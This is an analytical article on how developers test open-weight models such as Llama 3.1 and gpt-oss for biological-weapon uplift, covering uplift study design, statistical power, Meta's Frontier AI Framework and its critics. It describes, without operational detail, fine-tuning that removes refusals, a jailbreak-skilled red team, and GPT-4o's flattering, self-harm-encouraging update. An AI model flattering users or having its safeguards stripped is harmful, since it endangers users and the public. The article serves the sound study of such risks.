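# Biological risk testing in open-weight model releases, from Llama 3.1 to gpt-oss

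## What can a biology test tell a developer before it publishes a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families. Biological risk testing is an attempt to measure how much such a model could help someone make or use a biological weapon. Several developers have cited the results as grounds for publishing a model. How well the results support that decision depends on which version of the model the developer tested, how it ran the tests, and what it compared the results with.

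### What a developer gives up with the weights

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Training adjusts these numbers using a vast amount of text. The larger of the two gpt-oss models has 116.8 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they fit in a file of about 61 gigabytes, which a single data-centre graphics chip can hold. Most releases of a model's weights leave out the training data and code, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source".

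A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on its own servers, so every question and answer passes through them. It can watch for suspicious patterns of use and close the accounts behind them. It can also use separate programs to scan questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. If the model causes problems, the company can withdraw it.

Publishing a model's weights removes all of these controls, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The model now runs on other people's hardware, where the developer cannot read logs or close accounts. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch it off. The developer also cannot recall the weights, which Casper and colleagues illustrate by contrasting two OpenAI products. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o,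 a model it hosts itself, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. A hosting site can delete its copy of a file, but people who already have the file can keep sharing it.

Many users want a model that its developer can't control. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), counted small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals among those who gain from open weights. A hospital or a bank can run such a model without sending its data to anyone. NTIA points out that users also get around the safeguards on hosted models, with cleverly worded prompts or through the customisation services that developers sell. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the host can respond afterwards.

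One protection that remains in the weights after release is refusal, the model's trained habit of declining harmful requests. Further training can remove it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero while keeping its general ability intact. Most people who download a model could not do this and do not want to, but Tse and colleagues note that one capable team can strip the safeguards and re-release the altered model for anyone to download and run as it is.

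### Refusing, knowing and helping

"Biology test" covers three different measurements. A tester can count how often the model declines harmful requests, or find out what it knows by asking it questions that have right answers. A tester can also check for uplift, which is any improvement in how well people do a task when they have the model.

A model that refuses every dangerous question in a test may still be able to answer them all. Even if it can supply a great deal of information, it may be of little use to a novice who cannot tell which questions matter, cannot spot a wrong answer, or lacks tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to learn from written sources. An attacker also needs more than information. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include Meta and OpenAI, cautions that better information may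 not overcome the need for a laboratory and dangerous materials.

Developers' own thresholds are mostly about uplift. The same brief compares the published safety policies of six companies and finds that they use slight variations on one threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources open to them. OpenAI's version is the High capability level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. None of the six policies specifies how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum concedes that developers have to use their judgement. But most of the tests developers run measure knowledge, so someone has to infer from what the model knows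 what a person could do with it.

### Four kinds of evidence

A question benchmark, a fixed set of questions usually marked by a computer, is the cheapest evidence to collect and the easiest to repeat. Testers can use it to compare models with each other or, if specialists have answered the same questions, with human experts. Few benchmarks contain direct questions about how to make a weapon. Most are proxy benchmarks, which use scores on harmless or semi-sensitive questions as a stand-in for the dangerous ability. A typical question describes an ordinary laboratory procedure that has gone wrong and asks for the mistake. It is still unsettled how well these scores predict laboratory work.

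In a controlled uplift study, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups and give both the same task, which may be desk work, such as writing a plan, or work at a laboratory bench. One group has the model, and the other has only existing tools such as internet search. The difference between their results is the uplift. This method addresses the companies' thresholds more directly than any other, but its results are easy to misread when they show no significant difference. A study's statistical power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and that chance is low when there are few participants. A study of two small groups can therefore find no significant difference even if the uplift is large enough to matter a good deal.

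In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model interactively, often acting out an attack, and adapt their approach to its answers. The Frontier Model Forum's preliminary taxonomy of biological evaluations distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarks because it is interactive and is used to find risks that nobody had listed beforehand. The experts compare the model's output with their own understanding of what an attacker would need, which makes the method flexible but also makes the verdict depend on who the experts are. Red-teaming doesn't show what the same people could have done with a search engine unless the organisers add a control group, as RAND, a US research institute, did in a study that the Forum lists under both headings.

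The remaining kind of evidence comes from testing a deliberately modified model, though the method of questioning may stay the same. The mildest modification produces a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to comply with every request. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss. In what it calls malicious fine-tuning (MFT), its researchers trained the model as an attacker would, first to stop refusing and then to do better at biology. Tests of this kind compare the modified model with the original, then with other models and experts. Tse and colleagues consider these tests necessary before any open-weight release near the frontier, because ordinary question-and-answer testing gives only a lower bound on the worst a model can do.

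The Frontier Model Forum considers uplift studies well suited to testing whether a model helps non-experts troubleshoot, and benchmarks well suited to testing whether it has harmful knowledge. It doubts that any single evaluation could show that a model has crossed a threshold.

### What a score can support

Testers have to draw out a model's ability before they can measure it, a process called elicitation. It includes removing refusals, giving the model a web browser, allowing it more time to reason, and training it on relevant material. Poor elicitation produces a low score that looks the same as one caused by a real lack of knowledge.

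Developers mostly use biology benchmarks as rule-out evaluations, in which a poor score is evidence of safety but a good score does not prove danger. If making a weapon requires fixing failed experiments, then a model that cannot find the fault in a failed experiment cannot guide a novice through the whole process, though a model that can find it may still lack other necessary skills. Wallace and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their tests of computer hacking, where a weak result is a strong sign that key skills are missing but a strong result does not guarantee High capability. The inference from a poor score to safety fails if the tested skill was never necessary, or if the model had the skill and the testers did not bring it out.

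Suppose a developer tests its new model on 100 biology questions, of which human experts answer 50 correctly. The version it intends to release declines half of the questions and answers 30 of the other 50 correctly, so it scores 30%. The developer then makes a helpful-only copy, which attempts every question and scores 60%. The model learned no biology between the two runs, but its score rose from below the experts' to above it because the copy didn't decline any questions.

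The 30% is a fair guide for a company that plans to keep the model on its own servers. It is roughly what an ordinary user would get, and the company can back up the refusals with filters and bans, though it would still have to test how easily users can persuade the model to answer. The figure is almost useless for deciding whether to publish the weights. A developer that had set its threshold at the expert score of 50% would see 30%, rule out the danger, and release a model whose low score came from refusals that the first competent attacker will remove.

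The 60% score is the one to use in deciding whether to publish the weights, and it is above the expert score, so the test has not ruled out the danger. Nor has it shown that a novice could build anything with this model, since the questions are proxies and nobody has yet watched a novice try. The score supports holding the weights back while the developer runs a more demanding test, such as an uplift study or a set of problems closer to hands-on work. If the helpful-only copy had scored 35%, the developer could have argued that the model lacked the knowledge, but only after also trying what a serious attacker would try, such as adding a browser and some specialised training, which might raise the score to 55%.

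On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, Wallace and colleagues put the expert score at about 20%. The released gpt-oss model scored about 0% because it always refused, while a modified version scored above the experts.

The expert figure needs as much care as the model's, because it can determine whether a model counts as "expert level." On another of OpenAI's tests, a multiple-choice set about tacit knowledge, the answer that experts most often chose was right 80% of the time, while a specialist at the 80th percentile scored 63%. OpenAI reports that every model it tested scored above 63% and none above 80%.

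A developer that hosts its model can respond to a worrying test result by adding safeguards and still releasing the model. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review of research on AI risks, records that three leading developers did this with new models after their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. An open-weight developer has much less room to do this, because most of those safeguards run on its servers and would not be released with the weights. It can give vetted researchers access first, or offer the model only as a hosted service for a time. Once it publishes the weights, it is relying on the limits of the model's abilities and whatever part of the refusal training survives. Tse and colleagues conclude that the threshold for dangerous ability should be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

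Comparing the new model with those already free to download can reverse the decision. Suppose that one of them scores 58% on the invented test once someone has removed its refusals. The new release would then add only two points. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models, the internet and textbooks already make possible, and on this test it would be small. Absolute risk is the total risk that the model makes possible, whatever else is available. The older model's score does not change that risk, and the new model still outscores the experts. A developer could therefore make a case for publishing based on marginal risk alone, or for waiting based on absolute risk. NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, but added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. The two models also have to be tested under the same conditions.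 Comparing the new model's 60% with an older model's score with refusals still in place would exaggerate the marginal risk, and comparing the new model's 30% with the older model's 58% would hide it.

### The releases in order

The main releases and documents fall within thirteen months.

- July 2024: Meta releases Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Its research paper reports a controlled uplift study.
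- February 2025: Meta publishes its Frontier AI Framework, which sets thresholds for biological and other severe risks.
- April 2025: Meta releases the first Llama 4 models.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with a model card and a paper on malicious fine-tuning.

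## What did Meta's study before the Llama 3.1 405B release show?

Before publishing the weights of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, Meta compared people using the 405-billion-parameter version with people using only the internet. It had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what a malicious actor could do, according to the one paragraph on chemical and biological weapons in its release announcement, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the research paper by Meta's Llama Team, gives a fuller account in five paragraphs.

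Meta's five paragraphs on the study were still more detailed than its policy statement for an AI safety summit the year before. In that statement, Meta wrote that it had tested whether Llama 2 could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated".

### Six hours to write a plan

Meta gave teams of two people six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. The plan had to cover four stages, from acquiring an agent to delivering it, and deal with obstacles such as restricted materials, laboratory work and the need for secrecy. Meta grouped participants by skill into low-skill teams, whose members had no formal training, and moderate-skill teams, whose members had some formal training and practical experience in science or operations.

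Some teams had only the internet, and the others also had Llama 3. Meta had given the model tools to search the web, read PDF documents, run Python code and send calculations to Wolfram Alpha, an online service for mathematics and science. Meta had also collected several hundred relevant scientific papers by keyword search and loaded them into a library for the model. When someone asked a question, software found matching passages in the library and passed them to the model along with the question, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation.

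Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan's four stages on criteria such as scientific accuracy, level of detail, and the chances of avoiding detection and succeeding. They reconciled their scores through a Delphi process, in which experts first score separately, then hear one another's reasons and score again. Meta combined the stage scores into one overall score for each plan.

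The teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher than the teams without it. Meta got the same result when it analyzed the 405-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions separately, and when it split the chemical scenarios from the biological ones. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, by convention less than 5% of the time.

Meta discussed the results with weapons specialists and concluded that there was a "low risk that release of Llama 3 models will increase ecosystem risk" from chemical or biological attacks. This is a claim about marginal risk, because the baseline was what people could already do using the internet. It also goes well beyond the study's finding of "no significant uplift". A study can fail to find an uplift because there is none, because it had too few teams to detect one, or because the teams used a weaker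 or less willing model than an attacker would have. Meta needed to rule out the last two explanations to conclude that the risk was low.

Meta's announcement also differs from the study in a smaller way. Meta said it tested whether the model would help people "plan or carry out attacks", but the participants only wrote plans.

### What Meta left out

Meta did not publish the number of teams, their scores, or the size of the difference between the two groups. It gave no confidence interval (the range of true differences compatible with the data). It also did not state whether it assigned teams at random, whether the experts knew which plans came from teams with the model, or how it weighted the four stages in the overall score. Meta did not report whether it had removed the model's refusals or how often the model refused.

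It is reasonable to withhold the scenarios and the best plans because publishing them could help an attacker, but publishing the number of teams probably would not. Meta did report the number of participants in a computer hacking study described on the same page of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. In that study, 62 volunteers (31 experts and 31 novices) attempted one hacking challenge without Llama 3 405B and a similar one with it.

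Meta did not disclose the sample size of the weapons study. It said that a preliminary study, which included "a robust power analysis", had confirmed that the sample was large enough. A power analysis calculates how many teams are needed to detect an effect of a chosen size, and a small study can be large enough to detect an enormous effect. Meta did not disclose the effect size it chose, so outsiders cannot tell how small an effect the study could reliably detect.

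Pooling the scores can also obscure an improvement at a single stage. If the model raises a team's score by two points out of ten at one stage and makes no difference at the other three, the equally weighted overall score rises by only half a point, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation between teams. That half point is a fair summary if the other three stages are beyond the team anyway, but it seriously understates the model's effect if the one stage was the obstacle. Results for each stage would have helped readers tell these cases apart.

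### How much uplift could a study miss?

In a hypothetical study, 20 teams have the model and 20 have only the internet. Some teams will do better than others whatever tools they have, and the standard deviation is the usual measure of this spread. Researchers express uplift as a multiple of it. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the model adds 4 points on average, the uplift is 0.4 standard deviations.

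For two equal groups, the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ n)

standard deviations, where n is the number of teams in each arm. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for a difference in either direction. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80% statistical power, or four chances in five of detecting a real effect. With 20 teams per arm, the square root is about 0.32 and the answer is about 0.9.

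An effect of 0.9 standard deviations is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team with the model would outscore about four-fifths of the teams without it. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, would reduce the 0.9 to about 0.8 standard deviations.

An uplift of 0.4 is smaller but hardly negligible, since the average team with the model would still beat about two-thirds of the others. The invented study would detect it only about one time in four. Turning the formula round gives the number of teams needed for 80% power:

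2 × (2.80 ÷ 0.4)² = 98 per arm

That is 196 teams, or 392 people working in pairs, and specialists would have to read and mark 196 attack plans.

Suppose the two groups in the 20-team study finish with the same average. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about 0.6 standard deviations below zero to 0.6 above. The researchers could correctly report that they had found no significant uplift, even though their data would be compatible with an uplift of half a standard deviation. Readers therefore need the interval to know how large an effect the study has ruled out.

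Subgroup comparisons include fewer teams, so they can detect only a larger uplift than the whole study can. If 10 of the 20 model teams had used the 405-billion-parameter version, comparing them with the 20 internet-only teams would raise the smallest detectable effect to about 1.1 standard deviations. Limiting that comparison to the biological scenarios would roughly halve both groups. Non-significant results across several subgroups therefore add little reassurance. Meta's examples of subgroups also leave out the low-skill teams, although developers' thresholds are mainly about novices.

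Meta's study may have been much larger than this. If it had a hundred teams per arm, its result would be decent evidence against a moderate uplift in planning, at least for the model as tested, but with only ten per arm it would be weak evidence against any uplift that wasn't very large.

### The RAND and OpenAI studies of early 2024

In its announcement, Meta described its approach as consistent with earlier research on other high-performing models. Two such studies, both published in January 2024, included the kinds of figures missing from Meta's paper.

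RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested teams of three, who acted as attackers and planned a biological attack in one of four fictional situations. For each situation, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet and a different language model each. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals, who worked through five research tasks with either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone.

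| | RAND | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 main teams of three | 50 biology experts and 50 students | Teams of two, number not given |
| Time allowed | Up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks | Five-hour session | Six-hour session |
| Model | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1, 70B and 405B versions |
| Refusals | In place | Removed for experts, in place for students | Not stated |
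| Average change with the model | 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students | Not given |
| Statistically significant | No | No, after a correction for multiple tests | No |

RAND published every team's score, so readers can calculate a confidence interval for the models' effect. The interval is wide because only four teams were internet-only and eight had a model. The results are compatible with the models having changed the average plan's score by anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better, compared with an internet-only average of 3.52. No plan in the study reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale.

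Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what language models of the time could assist with, but they also listed reasons why the study might have missed an effect. One was that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. They added three teams to the original 12. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they produced the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 even though they had a model. The third, which was skilled at getting round models' safeguards, scored highest, apparently because its members read the academic literature well; the researchers found that the jailbreaking skills had not helped. Its score should also be discounted, because it came from half the usual number of experts, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on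 average.

The standard deviation measures differences of this kind between teams. The larger it is, the more points a model has to add before a study can detect the gain. Meta sorted participants by skill, which should have made smaller gains somewhat easier to detect if its analysis took the sorting into account.

OpenAI's study was larger, but each comparison was between about 25 people with GPT-4 and 25 without. By the formula above, that is enough to detect an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect "only very large effect sizes". It didn't recruit more people partly because of cost and partly because every participant would learn something about creating biological threats. Any developer that wants a more sensitive study has to expose more people to dangerous information.

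People with GPT-4 scored higher in both groups, and on two of the five tasks the students who had it matched the experts who did not. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction. This correction sets a stricter standard for each test when researchers run many at once, because more tests make it more likely that at least one will produce a striking result by chance. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that if it had tested only total accuracy, and so made no correction, the difference would have been significant.

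Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that this correction drew public criticism. He also pointed out that in both studies the same difference in scores could have been statistically significant with many more participants. OpenAI had some sympathy with this criticism, observing that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, whereas in a test for dangerous abilities, missing a real danger may be much worse. It took its own results as a sign that GPT-4 without refusals may help experts find information about biological threats, and called the overall uplift mild at most. It also admitted that nobody yet knew how much more access to information would be dangerous.

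In January, OpenAI treated a non-significant result as a possible small effect that needed more research, while six months later Meta treated one as grounds for "low risk". The difference may be justified, because Meta's scores may have been closer together than OpenAI's, but there is no way to tell without the scores.

### Which version of Llama did the teams use?

Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group seeking federal safety standards for AI, raised a different objection. In *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), the group argued that, as far as it could tell, Meta had tested only the version it had trained to avoid dangerous behaviour. It called this "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system", noting that researchers had stripped the safety training from Llama 2 for $200.

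Meta's own release strengthens this objection. Pre-training on large amounts of text gives Meta's models most of their knowledge, and post-training then teaches them to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, among other things. Meta published the 405-billion-parameter model both before and after post-training, so anyone could download a version that had never learned to refuse. That version would be awkward to use as it was because it hadn't learned to follow instructions either, but a user with the right skills and hardware could train it to follow them without adding the refusals.

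Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, made much the same argument in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024). He would count Meta's result only if the teams had a deliberately unsafe version of the model, and even then only in part, because an attacker could improve the model with further training and additional software.

RAND's study shows how refusals can produce a reassuring result. One of its two models refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the internet, and their scores were close to those of the internet-only teams. Mouton and colleagues thought the refusals probably explained this. A null result like that is very weak evidence about what the same model could do with its refusals removed.

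One point in Meta's defence is that its critics were drawing conclusions from what it left out. Meta did not state which version of the model the teams used, and it may have given them one that did not refuse requests. If so, it is odd that Meta didn't say so, since that would have answered the most obvious criticism of the study.

Even if the refusals were in place, they may not have mattered much. OpenAI's students used the standard GPT-4, and a simple text search found refusals in only about 10% of their conversations, against about 1% for the experts with the special version. (Both figures include a few technical errors.) The students spent some time trying to get round the safeguards. If Llama 3 behaved as GPT-4 did for those students, refusals would have slowed Meta's teams down but not kept them from getting what the model knew, whereas if it behaved like RAND's more reluctant model,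 the comparison would have been nearly useless. Meta could have shown which was closer to the truth just by counting the refusals in its teams' conversations.

In another respect, Meta tried harder than its predecessors to bring out what the model could do. OpenAI had given its participants GPT-4 without tools, and admitted that browsing and data analysis could have made the model much more useful. Meta supplied search, code execution and a ready-made library of papers. An attacker could add similar tools to a downloaded model, so including them made the test more realistic. Meta also worked with outside experts and tested people at two levels of skill. The Center for AI Policy credited Meta for doing the study voluntarily.

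There was also evidence from outside the study. Meta's paper presents Llama 3 405B as comparable to GPT-4, which had been available through OpenAI's services for over a year, and OpenAI's experts had used a version of GPT-4 without refusals. If that model provided at most a mild uplift, a model of similar ability would probably not provide a large one. Mowshowitz reasoned in roughly the same way. Based on what people already knew about models at the level of GPT-4, he put the chance that Llama 3.1 405B was safe enough at over 99%, but he added that Meta's tests had not shown this. He worried that if Meta kept publishing more capable models, one of them would eventually be dangerous and tests like these would fail to reveal it.

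His position fits the published evidence better than either Meta's or the claim that the release was reckless. In July 2024 there were decent reasons to think that Llama 3.1 would add little to the risk of a biological attack, but they were not conclusive, and most came from experience with other models. OpenAI measured its largest gain among the experts who had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, and its study was too small to rule out a larger one. Meta's study could have added much to this evidence if the company had published the number of teams and the confidence interval, and had confirmed that the model did not refuse.

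Later researchers used other methods. RAND researchers questioned Llama 3.1 405B itself in dialogues they reported in 2025, and before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested a deliberately modified version of it. Uplift studies continued, but with a different comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a trial with human participants in which Beam, a newer model, showed no gain over a comparable open model.

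## What would Meta's Frontier AI Framework count as too dangerous to release?

Meta released Llama 3.1 after reporting no significant uplift, but did not say publicly how much uplift would have stopped the release. It first gave a general answer on 3 February 2025 in the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), its policy on when to withhold a model and when to stop training one. In May 2024, Meta had promised to set such thresholds when it signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. The published framework is labelled "version 1.1", though Meta's later change log lists no earlier version.

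Meta would not release a model that gave "significant" uplift towards one of the attacks its framework describes. It would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of those attacks, meaning the attack could not happen without the model, if no safeguard would help. How strict these rules are depends on those two terms. Meta leaves the meaning of "significant" to its senior staff and defines "uniquely enable" in an appendix.

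### From a catastrophe to a test

Meta works backwards from the harm. It first lists catastrophic outcomes that it wants to prevent, three of which involve chemical or biological weapons:

- CB 1: known chemical and biological weapons of medium impact spread to people with low or moderate skill.
- CB 2: highly skilled groups obtain high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known ones.
- CB 3: highly skilled groups develop high-impact biological weapons with new properties.

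An outcome must meet four conditions to get on the list. There must be a plausible path to it that Meta can at least partly simulate. The harm must be catastrophic, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy once it has begun. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning the people in question could not already achieve it at that scale and cost with existing tools.

For each outcome, Meta writes one or two threat scenarios, which are short descriptions of how particular people might use a model to cause it. In one scenario for CB 1, a small group with little training learns enough to succeed at complex laboratory work. Meta then lists the enabling capabilities a model would need for this. Benchmarks can measure these capabilities, which include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, doctoral-level skill in the relevant speciality, and the ability to explain technical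 material to non-experts.

A scenario covers only an essential part of the path to the catastrophe. Meta reasons that if its model can't enable people to complete that part, it can't bring about the catastrophe. This is a rule-out evaluation, so its conclusion holds only if that part really is essential.

Meta first checks an early version of the model for the enabling capabilities. If the model falls short, training continues. If it does well enough on all of them, Meta tests whether the model would enable the scenario itself, and may also run an uplift study to measure how much the model helps. Testers are supposed to give the model the tools that a particular attacker might add, and they may consider the attacker's budget and access to a laboratory. Meta does not commit to a fixed set of tests or give pass marks, because it considers the science of evaluation too immature. A leadership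 team makes the final decision.

### Three levels of risk

| Level | What puts a model there | What Meta will do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | It would not give significant uplift towards any threat scenario | Release it, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the type of release |
| High | It gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry one out | Withhold it, limit access to a core research team, and add safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate |
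| Critical | It would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and safeguards cannot remove that risk in the planned deployment | Stop development, limit access to a small number of experts, and look for safeguards and for other barriers to the catastrophe |

A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A model does not meet this definition if the attackers could still carry out the scenario with their other resources, including textbooks, search engines and other companies' models. The definition suits CB 1, where novices either manage the work or fail. It is an awkward fit for CB 3, whose one scenario is a well-resourced group speeding up the development of a new weapon, because a model could save such a group years without being necessary.

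Meta can lower a critical rating to high after further testing. It first pauses development and looks for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds them to the framework as new scenarios and tests the model again. This is sensible if the new barriers are real, but it lets Meta change the standard after a model has failed it.

Meta withholds models rated high or critical, so the distinction makes no difference to anyone waiting to download the weights. It matters inside the company, where a model rated high stays with its research team and development can continue. That affects how easily someone could steal the model and what Meta builds next. At both levels, Meta first looks for safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate, after which it could release the model.

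Because the framework judges risk under the planned deployment, a dangerous model might be acceptable as a hosted service, where Meta can use filters and account bans, but critical as a download. Read literally, the framework would then require Meta to stop developing a model that it could safely host, if it had planned to release the weights. Meta would presumably change the release plan instead.

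### Three invented models

Suppose a model doubles a novice team's chance of completing one of the scenarios. It would naturally be rated High if Meta's experts and senior decision-makers judged the uplift to be significant, but the size of a doubling depends on the starting chance. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% would add one success in every hundred attempts, while raising it from 40% to 80% would add forty. The smaller change would also be hard to detect, because an uplift study would need about 2,300 teams in each group for 80% statistical power, compared with about 22 for the larger change.

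Even the jump from 40% to 80% does not clearly fit either level. Meta reserves the high level for models that do not enable a scenario, and this model enables it for 40 teams in 100. It is not clearly critical either, because another 40 would have succeeded without it, and Meta doesn't explain whether "would not occur" refers to one team or to all the teams that might try. If 40% of novice teams can already succeed, the outcome may also no longer be "net new", and Meta could remove it from the framework.

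Meta's framework judges marginal risk and sets no upper limit on absolute risk. A model that could take novices through a whole scenario, but helps no more than a rival's public model, would be rated moderate, and Meta could release it however much it helps. It wouldn't be critical, because attackers could use the rival's model instead. It also wouldn't give significant uplift, because Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including "existing AI models".

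The answer is less clear if the rival's model is available only as a hosted service, with its owner's filters and bans in place. An attacker might get much more from Meta's downloadable model even if both models contain the same knowledge. Meta doesn't specify whether the models the comparison group uses should have their safeguards in place.

Finally, a team might be able to manage every step of a scenario except one, and a model might be the only thing that can get them through it. This model is critical by definition, unless safeguards can remove the risk, because the scenario would not occur without it. But Meta's tests might not show this. The first round looks for all the enabling capabilities, so a model that is excellent at one step and poor at the rest would look safe. Meta could still catch the model, since it also compares new models with similar existing ones and may choose to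 run an uplift study, but the framework doesn't require that study in a case like this.

If a rival then released a model that could supply the same step, Meta's model would no longer be unique, and its risk rating could drop from critical to moderate without any change to the model.

### Objections to the thresholds

Three days after Meta published the framework, the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that had criticised Meta's Llama 3.1 testing, raised some of these problems in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025). The group began by welcoming Meta's acknowledgement that some models may be too dangerous to release, which it called a "refreshing concession" from a company that campaigns for open models. It also approved of Meta's attention to both governments and private groups as possible attackers.

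The group's main complaint was about the word "uniquely". It asked whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Meta's appendix comes close to saying that a model with an equally capable substitute doesn't count, as the group feared. The question about human experts is easier for Meta, because its outcomes specify the attackers' skill. A model could still be unique for a group of novices who have no experts to help them.

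The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model must have every enabling capability to reach a threshold, so one that helped with a single important step would not reach it. This criticism is fair for the first round of tests but weaker for the high level, which Meta defines broadly enough to include a model that greatly improves performance on one key task. Finally, the group said that no US law at the time required Meta to keep its promises.

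Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Meta came fourth with 21%, slightly above the median of 18% and well below Anthropic's 34%, the highest score. Its marks were uneven:

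| What Stelling and colleagues scored | Meta | How Meta compared |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling how a risk leads to harm | 41% | Highest of the twelve |
| Defining how much risk is acceptable | 22% | Highest of the twelve |
| Committing to halt if safeguards fall short | 50% | Joint highest, with three others |
| Stating what safeguards against misuse must achieve | 10% | OpenAI scored highest, with 75% |
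| Governance | 15% | Median 20% |

Meta did well on modelling because it published concrete scenarios and explained how it arrived at them. It did badly on safeguards because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining what safeguards would have to achieve. It listed examples such as further training, misuse filters and staged release, but did not specify which ones a model would need at each risk level. Readers therefore cannot tell what Meta would have to do before releasing a model it rated high risk.

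Stelling and colleagues noticed another gap. Meta committed to attacking its own safeguards, with jailbreaks and similar methods, only for models it was not considering for external release, so the commitment did not cover models it was considering releasing with open weights. If testing refusals in a downloadable model is pointless because users can train them away, as Meta could argue, then Meta should not count those refusals as reducing the risk.

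They also criticised "uniquely enable" because it measures risk against existing capabilities rather than absolute harm, so they gave Meta's clear promise to stop development only half marks. As the invented model that matches its rival shows, a policy can contain a firm promise to stop and still set a condition that few models will meet, especially when several companies release similar models within months of each other.

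Other gradings depend heavily on what the graders counted. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 scoring sheet, *Risk Identification*, gave Meta 33%, the highest of five companies, but no points for explaining why it had left some risks out or for searching for unknown ones. AI Lab Watch, which also rates companies on matters beyond their written policies, gave Meta 5% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, according to Stelling and colleagues. Their own scores for the two companies were 21% and 20%. Meta's written commitments therefore seem better than its wider safety record, but neither kind of score measures how well the company carries them out. The Llama 4 models, released two months after the framework, were an early chance to check how well it did so.

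### Outcomes or capabilities?

Most companies set capability thresholds, which require safeguards once a model can do a specified thing. Meta prefers outcome-based thresholds because the same ability can serve good and bad ends. A model that is good at finding faults in experiments could help a vaccine researcher as much as an attacker. That skill might be enough to trigger safeguards under a capability threshold, but Meta would still have to decide whether it changes what an attacker could achieve. Meta also expects a list of outcomes to stay useful longer than a list of capabilities, which change as the technology develops.

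The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes outcome-based thresholds as a possible link between capability thresholds and risk thresholds. Risk thresholds, which put a number on the likelihood and severity of harm, are the most direct measure but the hardest to apply, because nobody has good data on how often AI will contribute to a catastrophe. Capability thresholds are easier to test but can miss the circumstances in which people will use a model. The Forum's later brief on biology adds that outcome-based thresholds connect a model to real harm, but that developers may find it hard to write and test realistic scenarios. Meta belongs to the Forum, so its view is not entirely independent.

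In biology, the two approaches are more similar than they sound. Meta uses its scenarios to derive a list of capabilities, then tests for those first. The extra stage is to judge whether the capabilities would make a difference in an attack. That judgement can correct a misleading benchmark score, but it can also give the developer another reason to release. Outsiders cannot easily check it because Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios for security reasons.

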